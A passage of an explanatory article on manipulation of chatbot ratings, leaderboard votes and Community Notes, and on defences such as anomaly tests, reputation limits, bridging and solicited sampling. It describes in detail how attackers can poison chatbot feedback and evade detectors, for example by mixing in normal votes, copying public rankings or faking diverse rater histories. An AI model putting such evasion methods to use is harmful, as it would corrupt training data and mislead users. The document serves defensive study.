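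Fake raters of chatbots also have less need to resemble real users. On a user-based recommender, a fake profile influences a user's recommendations only if its ratings are similar to that user's. When a developer trains a chatbot on pooled ratings, a false rating can affect the model even if the account that gave it resembles no one else's. The attacker therefore needs filler ratings only as a disguise, and can avoid them by giving one rating from each account, which leaves no profile to examine. But attackers can't target an audience by imitating it, as they can in a segment attack. If they succeed, anyone who asks about the subject may see the result, including people who know it is wrong.

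Other findings don't depend on shared items. Lam and Riedl's attacks changed which films people saw but raised the system's average prediction error by at most 0.023 points. A general-knowledge test also failed to detect Hilel and colleagues' attack on a language model. Operators of both kinds of system therefore need to monitor the items or topics that someone might want to manipulate.

Lam and Riedl also recommended getting ratings of new or obscure items from trusted people, such as professional critics. A chatbot developer could do the same by paying annotators to judge answers on subjects with few honest ratings. This would protect those subjects even if the developer couldn't identify the attackers.

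Detection research is less useful against brigading by real people. In 2008, video game fans flooded the online sales page for *Spore* with complaints about its copy-protection software. Recommender researchers generally don't count this as a shilling attack, because the accounts belonged to real people who were entitled to their opinions. The annoyed subscribers who agree to downvote every short answer are also real people entitled to their opinions, so even a perfect detector of fake accounts would miss them.

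## How to detect anomalous raters of chatbots

An anomalous rater is an account whose ratings are improbable if it behaves like ordinary users. Recommender systems and Community Notes can compare people who rated the same items, but two chatbot users rarely rate the same answer. The operator of a chatbot or leaderboard therefore has to predict how an ordinary user would have voted, and compare each account with that prediction. The work has four steps:

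1. Estimate from past ratings how ordinary users vote.
2. Calculate how improbable each account's ratings are by that estimate.
3. Look for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspicious together, even if each account looks normal.
4. Decide what to do with the accounts that these checks flag.

### Testing an account as it votes

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS included a test for anomalous voters in their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. It treats each internet address as one user. A vote for the first model in a pair counts as 0 and a vote for the second as 1. Whenever the user votes, the test looks up earlier votes on the same two models and calculates:

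p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as the user's) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

If the user votes for the second model and 20% of earlier voters did the same, p is about 0.2. The test then combines the results of all the user's votes so far:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Each surprising vote raises M. The test flags the user if M passes a threshold that increases with the number of votes, j. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which describes how M would vary if an honest user's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

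The test checks at only five points in the first 100 votes, because checking after every vote would give honest users many chances to cross the threshold by bad luck. It allows each check a fifth of the total false-alarm rate, and picks the points at random so that users can't behave well only when they're checked.

Suppose the total false-alarm rate is 10% and a user keeps choosing models that only 20% of earlier voters chose. After 10 such votes, M is 32.2, below the threshold of 35.0. After 20 votes, M is 64.4, above the threshold of 60.4, so a check at that point would flag the user.

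The formula has two weak points. First, a vote for the first model always gives a p of 1, because every earlier vote is at least 0, so it adds nothing to M. Someone promoting a model that comes first in its pairs would pass unless the operator also ran the test in the other direction. Second, the threshold rises by about 2 with each vote, but a vote adds more than 2 to M only if fewer than 37% of earlier voters made the same choice. An account that always voted for a model with a 50% win rate would add 1.4 per vote and never reach the threshold.

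LMSYS tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed 100 times, and on 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users (52%) and wrongly flagged one normal user. The paper gives a "true positive" rate of 90%, which seems to refer to the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14, or 93%). The anomalous users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time, as a careful attacker would.

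Most people also vote too few times to be testable. Chatbot Arena's data at the time averaged 2.7 conversations per user. If an account stops after three votes, the chance that any of the five checks falls within those votes is only about one in seven. If one does, the test would flag the account only if about 8% or fewer of earlier voters had agreed with each vote. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

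*3D Arena* (2025) describes a simpler check on a site that ranks generators of 3D objects. The site counts how often each account agrees with the consensus, and flags the account if chance would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 times. If ordinary users agreed with the consensus in 70% of their votes, an account with 50 votes should agree about 35 times, and the site would flag it if it agreed 19 times or fewer.

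The check flagged 31 of 8,096 users. Chance alone would produce, on average, about 0.08 false alarms among that many people, so nearly all 31 probably did vote differently from everyone else. But some may have misunderstood the buttons or sincerely liked objects that others found ugly.

### Comparing an account with simulated voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed a different test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The operator uses past votes to estimate the probability that an ordinary user would cast each of the account's votes, then multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole sequence, L. The test statistic is:

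T = −2 × ln L

To find out how high T can go by chance, the operator simulates many honest voters by drawing their votes from the same probabilities. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as high as the account's. If it is below 0.01, the test flags the account.

Suppose an account votes in ten battles in which the favourite normally wins 80% of the time. An ordinary user would choose the underdog about twice, giving a T of 10.0. If the account chooses the underdog six times, T is 21.1. Only about 0.6% of simulated voters would score that high, so the test flags the account. Five underdogs would not be enough to flag it, because about 3.3% of honest voters would choose at least that many.

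The simulation makes this test more accurate than one based on the chi-squared distribution, which assumes that p-values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A vote between two models has only two or three possible results, so its p-value can take only a few values.

However, T is high only when an account favours models that usually lose. Someone promoting a strong model mostly votes for likely winners, which lowers T. Suppose an account chooses the same model in all 30 of its battles, and that model normally wins 55% of the time. The account would pass the likelihood test, yet an honest user would vote this way only about once in 60 million times. Even after allowing for the fact that the account could have favoured any of the 427 models on Arena's list, the chance is less than one in 100,000. An operator should therefore also check how often each account votes for each model. This check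 won't work on accounts that vote only a few times, because 9% of honest users would choose that model in all of their first four battles with it.

### Why copying the public rankings works

In the simulations, the likelihood test could identify attackers who always voted for their target and chose at random in other battles. It failed when attackers followed the public rankings in the other battles. Because the target appears so rarely, an attacker who votes in every battle can make about 98 of every 100 votes look ordinary, and the one or two false votes barely change T.

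Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggested catching this attacker by publishing slightly altered scores. The operator adds random noise to the scores before release and keeps the true ones private. Anyone who copies the published order will then make the operator's deliberate mistakes. The test compares two explanations of the account's votes:

ratio = probability of the votes under the published scores / probability under the true scores

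A high ratio suggests that the voter is copying. If both sets of probabilities are right, no other test can catch more copiers at the same false-alarm rate, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Suppose model A truly leads model B by 20 points, but the published scores put B ahead by 20. A vote for B is then 1.12 times as probable under the published scores as under the true ones. One such vote is weak evidence, but 40 in a row are 100 times as probable under the published scores. If both gaps were 100 points, eight votes in a row would give the same ratio.

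More noise makes copiers easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate. Huang, Nasr and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy as the average number of places that a model moved. This loss would be hard to accept at the top of Arena's text leaderboard, where the scores are so close that noise could put the wrong model first and decide the outcome of a bet on the ranking.

Adding noise to the scores also works only if attackers can't calculate the true ones. LMArena promised in its older policy to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena now releases a fraction of its data and still promises that anyone can audit the leaderboard. An operator would have to give up this kind of openness for the noise to be useful.

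### How the defences performed against stronger attacks

Min and colleagues tested three defences on their own simulated attacks. The simplest discarded an account's next 200 votes if it had made the same choice 100 times in a row, because an attacker who votes only when the target appears has to abstain in nearly all other battles. This cut the number of places the attack gained by 80%. Attackers can avoid this check by choosing at random when the target is absent.

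The likelihood test detected that random voting and the full version of the attack, which uses every battle to help the target. But when the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack kept more than 85% of its effect. The simpler version of the attack, which relies only on public scores, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

The third defence filtered individual votes instead of accounts, so it could still work if an attacker had many accounts. It discarded a vote if the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a set limit. With a limit of 70%, the two versions of the all-battles attack still raised the target by six and seven places, compared with about ten without the defence. With a limit of 90%, the defence made almost no difference.

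The 70% limit would also discard honest votes, because it would remove every loss by a model that leads its opponent by more than 147 points. If a model wins 80% of its battles against such an opponent, the filter would leave only the wins, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. The filter would also remove no votes between the models at the top of the leaderboard, which are so close that no result between them is improbable.

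### Finding accounts that act together

An attacker with thousands of accounts can cast so few votes from each that operators can't test the accounts individually. *InterPol* (2026) found in simulations that attackers need fewer battles when they are better at recognising anonymous models, which would leave operators with even less evidence per account. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends looking for coordinated voting and for sudden increases in votes that favour particular models.

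One way to detect anomalous raters is to pool the votes of accounts that share something other than their opinions, such as a sign-up date, a network or similar prompts. Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles among established users. In one week, new accounts vote in 300 of its battles and choose it 240 times, when about 165 would be expected. The standard deviation is about 9 votes, so an excess of 75 is far too large to be due to chance.

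The operator can also estimate the size of the campaign. If the attackers always chose the model and the other new users voted like established ones, about 167 of the 300 votes were false. The operator wouldn't know which ones, but could leave all 300 out of the ranking while investigating. The extra votes might still be sincere, for instance if a product launch had attracted the model's admirers.

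Fleisig and colleagues described one strategy in which attackers ask questions that suit their favoured model and then vote honestly. A test of votes can't catch this. The only sign would be in the prompts, such as a sudden rise in questions about one subject or in one language.

### Separating helpers from trolls in chatbot feedback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have no win rates to compare an account against. A developer can instead train a model on other people's ratings to predict what rating an answer should get, then check how often an account disagrees with the predictions. Researchers at Meta tested this approach a few months before ChatGPT was released, in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The users in the study labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half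 were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. The researchers divided it into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. They tried several ways of removing suspicious labels and trained a final classifier on the rest. The table shows how often that classifier was wrong on new messages.

| What the method removes | Error with half trolls | Error with helpers only |
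|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 4% |
| Each label that disagrees with the prediction | 19% | 5% |
| All labels from users who disagree too often | 23% | 6% |
| All labels from the worst users, then other labels that disagree | 12% | 5% |
| Labels with a low combined score | 15% | 4% |
| Every false label, using the true answers | 8% | 4% |

Removing all of a user's labels worked less well than removing individual labels, because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. The best method did both and found 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct.

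The combined score in the table uses a user's record without rejecting everything they submit:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust is the probability the prediction model assigned to the user's chosen label, and α is the weight on the individual label. With α at 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.6 would score 0.75 if the user's other labels averaged 0.9, and 0.45 if they averaged 0.3.

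None of the methods helped against what Ju and colleagues called gaslight trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering, 28% with the method that had worked best against ordinary trolls, and 38% with the method that removed whole users. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages, so the prediction model had little basis for labelling them unsafe.

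A company promoting its sleep supplement could benefit from the same weakness. If its accounts supplied most of the ratings on that product, a model trained on those ratings would learn to match them. The developer would need some trusted ratings on the subject to see how the company's ratings differ.

Ju and colleagues also used conversations from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A score based partly on a user's other messages identified bad messages better than one based on each message alone. These users had not labelled anything, so the test covered the detection of bad messages, not of false ratings.

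Meta's later papers on training with hearts and other user reactions don't describe using such a method.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

In the experiments by LMSYS and Meta, half the users were anomalous or trolls. On a real service, attackers are probably much rarer, which makes a flag much weaker evidence. If a is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, d the share of attackers that a test catches and f its false-alarm rate, then:

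share of flagged accounts that are attackers = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose a service has a million raters, of whom 1,000 are attackers. A test that catches 90% of attackers and has a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 900 attackers and 9,990 honest users. Only 8% of the 10,890 flagged accounts belong to attackers. The likelihood test's threshold of 0.01 allows the same false-alarm rate. If the service repeated the test every month on new votes, it would wrongly flag about 11% of honest users at least once in a year.

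The Chatbot Arena test would do worse. It caught 52% of anomalous users and flagged 4% of normal ones, although that 4% was a single user. At those rates, it would flag about 40,500 of the million raters, and 1.3% of those flagged would be attackers, compared with 93% in the original experiment.

If the false-alarm rate were lowered to 0.01% and the test still caught as many attackers, 90% of flagged accounts would be attackers, but a stricter threshold usually misses more attackers. The operator could instead apply a second test to the flagged accounts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first test, about 910 accounts would fail both, and 89% of those would be attackers. The second test should use different evidence, such as shared devices or sign-up times, because an honest user with unusual tastes could easily fail two tests based on votes.

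### What to do with flagged accounts

Banning all 10,890 accounts would punish nearly 10,000 honest people. Ignoring their ratings is milder and loses only 1% of the honest raters, but these raters are more likely than the rest to have minority tastes or to notice errors that others miss. Graduate students whom LMSYS asked to fact-check answers from a sample of battles disagreed with the original voters 17% to 27% of the time.

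Reading everything is rarely practical. The students took three to five minutes per battle, and at four minutes each, reviewing ten votes from every flagged account would take about 7,300 hours.

An operator can start by recalculating the ranking, or retraining a small reward model, without the flagged accounts. If the result hardly changes, working out which accounts are guilty is not urgent. If it changes a lot for one model or topic, reviewers can concentrate on the ratings that caused the change. The operator could also ask only the flagged users to pass a phone check before their ratings count again.

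### What companies have disclosed

Arena has disclosed the most about screening voters. LMSYS published its test in 2024. Arena added a filter in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the filter uses that test, what its threshold is, or how many honest voters it removes. Arena's evaluation policy of April 2026 doesn't mention screening votes or voters. Between late April and late October 2026, Arena logged new models, changes to scoring and corrections for bias, but no removal of suspicious votes.

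Meta has published its research on trolls and acknowledged that it did little to filter the heart reactions it trained on. OpenAI's two 2025 posts about sycophancy don't describe any checks on raters, though the company may have some.

Researchers run experiments on poisoned feedback outside the companies' own systems, so the results can't show whether Anthropic and Google screen the people who rate Claude and Gemini. Anyone deciding whether to trust that feedback should treat the screening as unknown rather than absent, and ask each company how many accounts it catches and what its false-alarm rate is.

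## Weighting raters by reputation and requiring agreement across opposed groups

An operator that can't tell which accounts are dishonest can still limit each account's influence. It can weight raters by reputation, based on how well their past ratings held up. It can also use bridging-based ranking, which measures support among people who usually disagree instead of total support. Both methods discard some honest ratings.

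### Influence that raters have to earn

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a reputation system for recommenders that puts a fixed limit on the damage fake accounts can do. Suppose a recommender predicts how much Alice will like a film, and the prediction changes after Bob rates the film. When Alice later rates it herself, the system raises Bob's reputation if his rating had brought the prediction closer to hers, and lowers it if not.

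Bob's record then limits how far his next rating can move a prediction:

largest possible harm from the next rating = net benefit of past ratings + c/n

Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it is willing to accept. A new account has no record, so it can do at most c/n damage, and n such accounts can do at most c together. The limit holds however few of the other raters are honest. Raters who want to maximize their influence also do best by rating honestly.

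Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because they start with the same small influence as every other new account. Suppose full influence is 1 and the operator will accept total damage of 10 from 1,000 fake accounts, so each newcomer starts with an influence of 0.01. If every useful rating multiplies that by 1.5, an honest rater needs 12 useful ratings to reach full influence. To withstand a million fake accounts, newcomers would have to start at 0.00001 and would need 29.

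Protection against a thousand times as many accounts therefore requires only 17 more ratings from each honest rater. That is still a lot for a site like Chatbot Arena, where the average user cast only 3.5 votes. After four votes, a newcomer who started at 0.01 would have about 5% of full influence, so the site would discard most of the information from most of its users.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami's 2008 summary of their work, reports a proof that any system with the same guarantee must sometimes discard an amount of honest information that grows with log(n/c). This happens because an informed rater looks much like a random guesser until the system has seen many of their ratings. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so a reputation system still needs phone checks, fees or some other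 obstacle to opening accounts.

### Behaving well first and cheating later

If a service gives raters full weight after ten good ratings, an attacker can have each account submit ten good ratings and then start cheating. The influence limiter makes this less rewarding by letting each account do only slightly more harm than the good it has already done.

The limiter adds up errors on all subjects and treats them as equivalent. A supplement company could build a good reputation by rating answers about cooking, then use it to distort answers about sleep. The predictions might be no worse overall, but people with insomnia would still get bad advice. An operator could keep a separate reputation for each topic, but honest raters would then have to build a new one for every topic. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that their system measures only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker might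 do more damage by distorting later predictions.

An attacker can build a reputation even more easily by voting for already popular items, since these votes are correct even though they help nobody. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues found a way to stop accounts from gaining reputation through such votes. They tested it on data from Digg, a website where people voted for interesting news stories and where companies could pay for votes.

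For each user, DSybil tracks how much to trust every other account. It can recommend a story if its combined trust in the accounts that voted for that story is high enough. If no story qualifies, DSybil picks one at random. When the user likes a story picked at random, DSybil doubles its trust in the accounts that voted for it, and gives a little to any that had none. When the user likes a story that already had enough trusted votes, no account gains trust, because the user didn't need more help. When a recommendation is bad, DSybil halves its trust in every account that voted for it.

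In tests of DSybil, about 12% of recommendations were bad even when each story had up to 10 billion fake votes and an average of only 1,239 honest ones. The rate fell to about 4% for users who had used DSybil for a month before the attack began. A weakness of the strategy is that attackers can keep honest voters from gaining trust by voting for good stories in large numbers.

DSybil works because Digg's users read many stories, gave frequent feedback and voted on the same stories as thousands of others. Chatbot users rarely rate the same answers, and a model trained on everyone's ratings can't have a different list of trusted raters for each user. A chatbot developer could instead have trusted annotators judge a sample of rated answers, then base each user's reputation on how often they agree with the annotators. A user who has rated only one or two answers would rarely be in the sample,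 so the developer would learn most about the users who rate most often.

Weighting raters by reputation, like detection, does little about real people with a shared agenda, such as the subscribers who downvote every short answer. Bridging, which requires agreement across opposed groups, addresses this problem more directly.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

On X, volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The Community Notes algorithm then fits this formula to all the ratings:

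predicted rating = average + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale that the algorithm infers from voting patterns alone, and that usually corresponds to political orientation. When a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their factors is positive, so the formula predicts a more favourable rating. The note intercept measures the support that remains after accounting for generosity and shared leanings.

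X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.40. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the note factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps out strongly one-sided notes.

The algorithm finds values that fit the ratings closely but are no larger than necessary. It penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes support to shared leanings where possible. The table shows the effect on a single note. It assumes that every rating is "helpful", that raters on one side have a factor of 0.5 and those on the other −0.5, and that the overall average and each rater's intercept are 0.17, their usual values.

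| Votes from one side | Votes from the other | Note factor | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | No |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.29 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 100 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 | Yes |

A hundred votes from one side count for less than 20 votes split evenly, and another 900 from the same side make almost no difference. A brigade that recruits only its own supporters therefore can't get a note shown just by adding votes. But a note with 100 votes from one side needs only four from the other side to be shown, so an attacker has a strong incentive to fake those four.

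### Blocking a note

Bridging makes a note hard to promote but easy to block, because either side can withhold its support. In the same calculation, the score of a note with ten helpful votes from each side would fall from 0.44 to 0.34 if five more people on one side rated it "not helpful".

Columbia Journalism Review described a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a Community Note on one of its X posts, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours but lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it, because notes can also lose their status when more people see and rate them in good faith. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another one had urged subscribers to rate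 notes.

Truong and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many hostile raters it would take to block notes systematically. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and generated 1.8 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's data. They then ran the open-source algorithm and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

In one test, coordinated raters voted honestly except on helpful notes from one side, which they marked down. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Suppression began when about 5% of raters were coordinated. If the honest raters were polarised or mainly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

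In another test, the hostile raters marked down helpful notes from both sides without coordinating, which took fewer people. When they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

The algorithm has a reputation filter that should have stopped the hostile raters. It ignores anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter removed most hostile raters while they were rare, but once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the decisions, so their ratings seemed accurate. When the hostile raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Reputation based on consensus can therefore fail suddenly when attackers become numerous enough to influence the consensus.

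Nobody is likely to control 20% of X's raters, who numbered more than 1.1 million in mid-2025, but a campaign that concentrated on a few notes could probably supply 20% of the ratings on each. The simulated notes had an average of 92 ratings each, so 20% was only about 18 hostile ratings per note. However, the simulated raters behaved according to the algorithm's assumptions about people, and X has safeguards beyond the basic rule that Truong and colleagues tested.

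Bridging also left at least 30% of helpful notes unpublished in the same simulations when every rater was honest. On X, only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 were published. Publication took an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

### Faking agreement

To promote a Community Note, an attacker needs accounts that seem to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, showed how to create them. The algorithm infers people's positions from their ratings, so an attacker can give each account a position by choosing which notes it rates as helpful. Accounts on opposite sides then all rate the target note as helpful. This is another version of behaving well first and cheating later, except that the history makes the accounts look diverse instead of reliable.

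X publishes the ratings with a 48-hour delay, so the attacker has to predict how the algorithm will score each note. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict this from the note's text. In a simulation, they assigned 100 accounts evenly spaced positions from −0.5 to 0.5 and had each rate 100 notes as a person in that position would. The accounts ended up spread between about −0.4 and 0.4, which was wide enough for the attack.

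The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift real notes above 0.40. The table shows the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes tested | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
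| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 10.7% of notes in the lower half, assumes that fake accounts can take up extreme positions. With the positions they reached in the simulation, the figure is 7.0%. The worst notes were safe from such a small attack, so the more realistic danger is a mediocre or slightly misleading note that already has some support.

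Selvam and colleagues put the cost of lifting one note at $30.50, which covers a month of phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten votes at 5 cents each. This leaves out building the voting histories, which would add $50 if the attacker paid people to cast 100 ratings per account. X also requires raters' accounts to be at least six months old, so an attacker who paid for the phone numbers throughout would spend about $230 in total. Almost anyone could still afford that, and the accounts could be reused.

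### When "not helpful" raises a score

The formula has an odd flaw. Sometimes a "not helpful" rating makes a note more likely to appear.

To score a note, the algorithm in effect draws a line through a graph of the note's ratings, with each rater's position on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The note intercept is the height of the line at position 0, in the middle. If all the ratings come from people near 0.5, the algorithm extrapolates to 0 as if support falls off towards the other side, so the note gets a low intercept.

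Now suppose someone at position 1 rates the note "not helpful". This pulls down the far end of the line, so the line falls less steeply towards the middle and is higher at 0. In effect, the algorithm treats rejection by an extreme partisan as a sign that the note isn't partisan. In the earlier example with 100 votes from one side, one such vote would raise the intercept from 0.28 to 0.34, whereas a "helpful" vote from the same person would raise it only to 0.29. Three "not helpful" votes would raise it past 0.40.

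X requires a note to have at least four helpful ratings from each side before it can appear. This would stop the trick, because the note has none from the other side. The rule does much less against accounts with faked positions, since an attacker can easily place four on each side.

### Asking a sample of raters

Several of X's other safeguards look for accounts that act together. One searches for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and can discard their ratings. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that depend on those raters' ratings. These checks make it risky to reuse accounts, but they are less useful against an attacker who wants to promote only one note.

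Selvam and colleagues therefore added a check in which attackers can't choose which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a special feed. The check calculates a second score from these ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

In the paper's example, X asks a random 1% of eligible accounts to rate each note, though X's actual rate may differ. An attacker who needed ten solicited ratings would have to control about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, raising the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Contributors can still rate any note they like, so X keeps the information that volunteers provide.

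As described, the check can only stop a note from appearing, so it would not restore a note that a Telegram channel had voted down. An operator could apply the same comparison to downvoting by asking more people to rate a well-rated item whenever it suddenly loses support.

This defence would suit chatbots well, because their operators already decide when to ask for a rating. When volunteered ratings are as rare as Meta AI's hearts, a group that rates at every opportunity has far more influence than its share of users. If a service with a million users asked randomly chosen accounts for ratings, an attacker with 200 fake accounts would receive only 0.02% of the requests. Many honest users would ignore the request, but even if only 5% of them replied and every fake account did, the attacker would supply only about 0.4% of the answers.

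The service has to sample accounts rather than conversations at random, because an attacker could get more rating requests by running a script that starts thousands of conversations. The service should also choose which answers people rate. Otherwise, an attacker could write a prompt that dictates the answer and wait to be asked about it.

Comparing volunteered ratings with solicited ones can also reveal a campaign. Suppose 90% of volunteers approve of answers that recommend a certain sleep supplement, but only 60% of 100 randomly chosen users do. The 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The volunteers may just be enthusiastic customers, but either way the developer should not train on their ratings as if they represented all users.

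### Combining reputation with bridging

After allowing for generosity and politics, the standard Community Notes formula treats every rater as equally good at judging notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, added a reputation weight:

predicted rating = average + rater intercept + rater weight × note intercept + rater factor × note factor

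The algorithm estimates each person's weight from their ratings. If someone rates at random or purely along party lines, their ratings don't depend on a note's quality, so their weight falls towards zero and they have little influence on the note intercept. This works better than rewarding consistency alone, which would favour a partisan who always votes the same way.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it matched the standard method's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. When the researchers added simulated attacks on notes from the opposing side, its scores moved substantially less than the standard method's. This suggests a reputation system can sometimes recover part of the honest information that bridging loses.

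But the weights come from the ratings, not from an independent check of the notes. A large enough group of attackers could therefore change the standard by which the algorithm judges them, as happened with the filter in Truong and colleagues' simulations. The accounts in Selvam and colleagues' attack might also earn high weights, because they choose their practice ratings partly according to each note's predicted quality, which this method rewards.

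### What would take the place of a note

Bridging needs many people to rate the same thing. On a leaderboard, models could take the place of notes, but most voters cast too few votes to reveal their position. A single score for each model would also hide problems on one topic, such as biased answers about an election.

A developer could show the same answer to many users and calculate an intercept for it, as X does for a note. This would work for a few thousand important questions, such as those about candidates, vaccines or well-known brands, but it can't cover the millions of other answers a chatbot gives each day.

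To cover those, the developer could train a reward model that estimates two properties of any answer from its text:

probability of a thumbs-up = σ(rater intercept + quality of answer + rater factor × leaning of answer)

The developer would train the chatbot only on the quality estimate. There is some reason to think this is possible, since the small model in Selvam and colleagues' attack predicted notes' intercepts and factors moderately well from the text. But they trained it on notes that already had scores from many raters, and chatbot answers have no such scores.

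The lack of shared ratings also creates a security problem. The Community Notes algorithm gives people with little history a factor close to zero, so it treats them as neutral. Goyal and colleagues point out that these raters have the most influence on a note's quality score. In the calculation used for the table of one-sided votes, 16 helpful ratings from accounts at position 0 would pass 0.40, the same total as eight from each side. A chatbot that used this formula would treat an attacker's new accounts as neutral raters. The developer should therefore leave raters out of the bridging score until they have enough history to reveal a position, even though this would exclude most users.

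Attempts to combine language models with bridging have so far focused on the notes themselves. Selvam and colleagues cite several projects from 2025 and 2026 that use language models in Community Notes, and Truong and colleagues warn that using models to help write notes could make coordinated manipulation easier. Writing notes is a good test of bridging as a training signal because many people rate the same note and the algorithm already scores it. Success there would not show that the method works on private conversations. Neither Meta's papers on users' reactions nor OpenAI's posts on sycophancy describe using agreement between opposed groups as a training signal.

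### Whether one political axis is enough

Community Notes uses a single scale partly because it has too little data to support more. A typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of notes, so estimates of each rater's position on several scales would be unreliable. Selvam and colleagues add that extra scales might pick up differences in writing style, tone or humour, and the algorithm would then look for agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't. One scale also describes American politics fairly well. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a single dimension explained more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

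Chatbot users disagree about many things besides politics, and the largest division in their ratings could easily be between people who want long answers and people who want short ones. An algorithm with one scale would then balance those two groups and ignore politics. This would help against the subscribers who downvote every short answer, because the algorithm would attribute their votes to a taste for length, but it wouldn't help against a political campaign that recruited equally from both groups.

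A commercial campaign may not have an opposing side. People on the left and the right buy sleep supplements, and no group of users opposes a particular brand. Ratings from 200 fake accounts with ordinary political histories would look like broad agreement.

A developer could choose the groups itself instead of having the algorithm find them. It could require approval from both clinicians and patients for medical answers, and from both beginners and experts for programming answers. For politics, it could fit a separate scale using only ratings of political answers, although keeping estimates of users' political views would create a privacy risk. Hand-picked groups are easier to understand than a scale the algorithm finds, but attackers who learn what the groups are can try to join each of them.

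### Whether agreement tracks truth

The evidence from fact-checking is fairly encouraging about the notes that appear. Goyal et al. and Truong et al. both cite studies in which groups of ordinary people were about as accurate as professional fact-checkers at judging misinformation. Goyal et al. specify that the groups were politically balanced.

A 2024 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Truong and colleagues, found that 74% of misleading posts on X that had accurate notes never displayed them. If one side rejects a fact, a bridging algorithm treats an accurate statement of it much like a partisan opinion.

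Requiring agreement across opposed groups can also favour non-political errors, because liberals and conservatives can be equally wrong about something like the size of a cake pan. A bridging algorithm would probably not have fixed OpenAI's sycophancy problem in 2025, because people with opposite views can each reward a chatbot for flattering or agreeing with them.

When a note doesn't get enough support from both sides, X shows the post without it, but a chatbot has to answer a question even when raters disagree. If training rewarded only answers that both sides liked, the chatbot could learn to be vague about any fact that one side disputes. Developers could avoid this by using bridging to judge whether an answer's tone is fair, and sources and expert annotators to judge whether the answer is accurate.

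## Training on suspect ratings and recovering from a campaign

Screening and weighting raters won't stop every false rating. A developer can prepare for the rest by limiting how far one campaign can change the model, checking each batch of ratings before release, and keeping the records it would need to undo the damage.

### Capping accounts and removing duplicates

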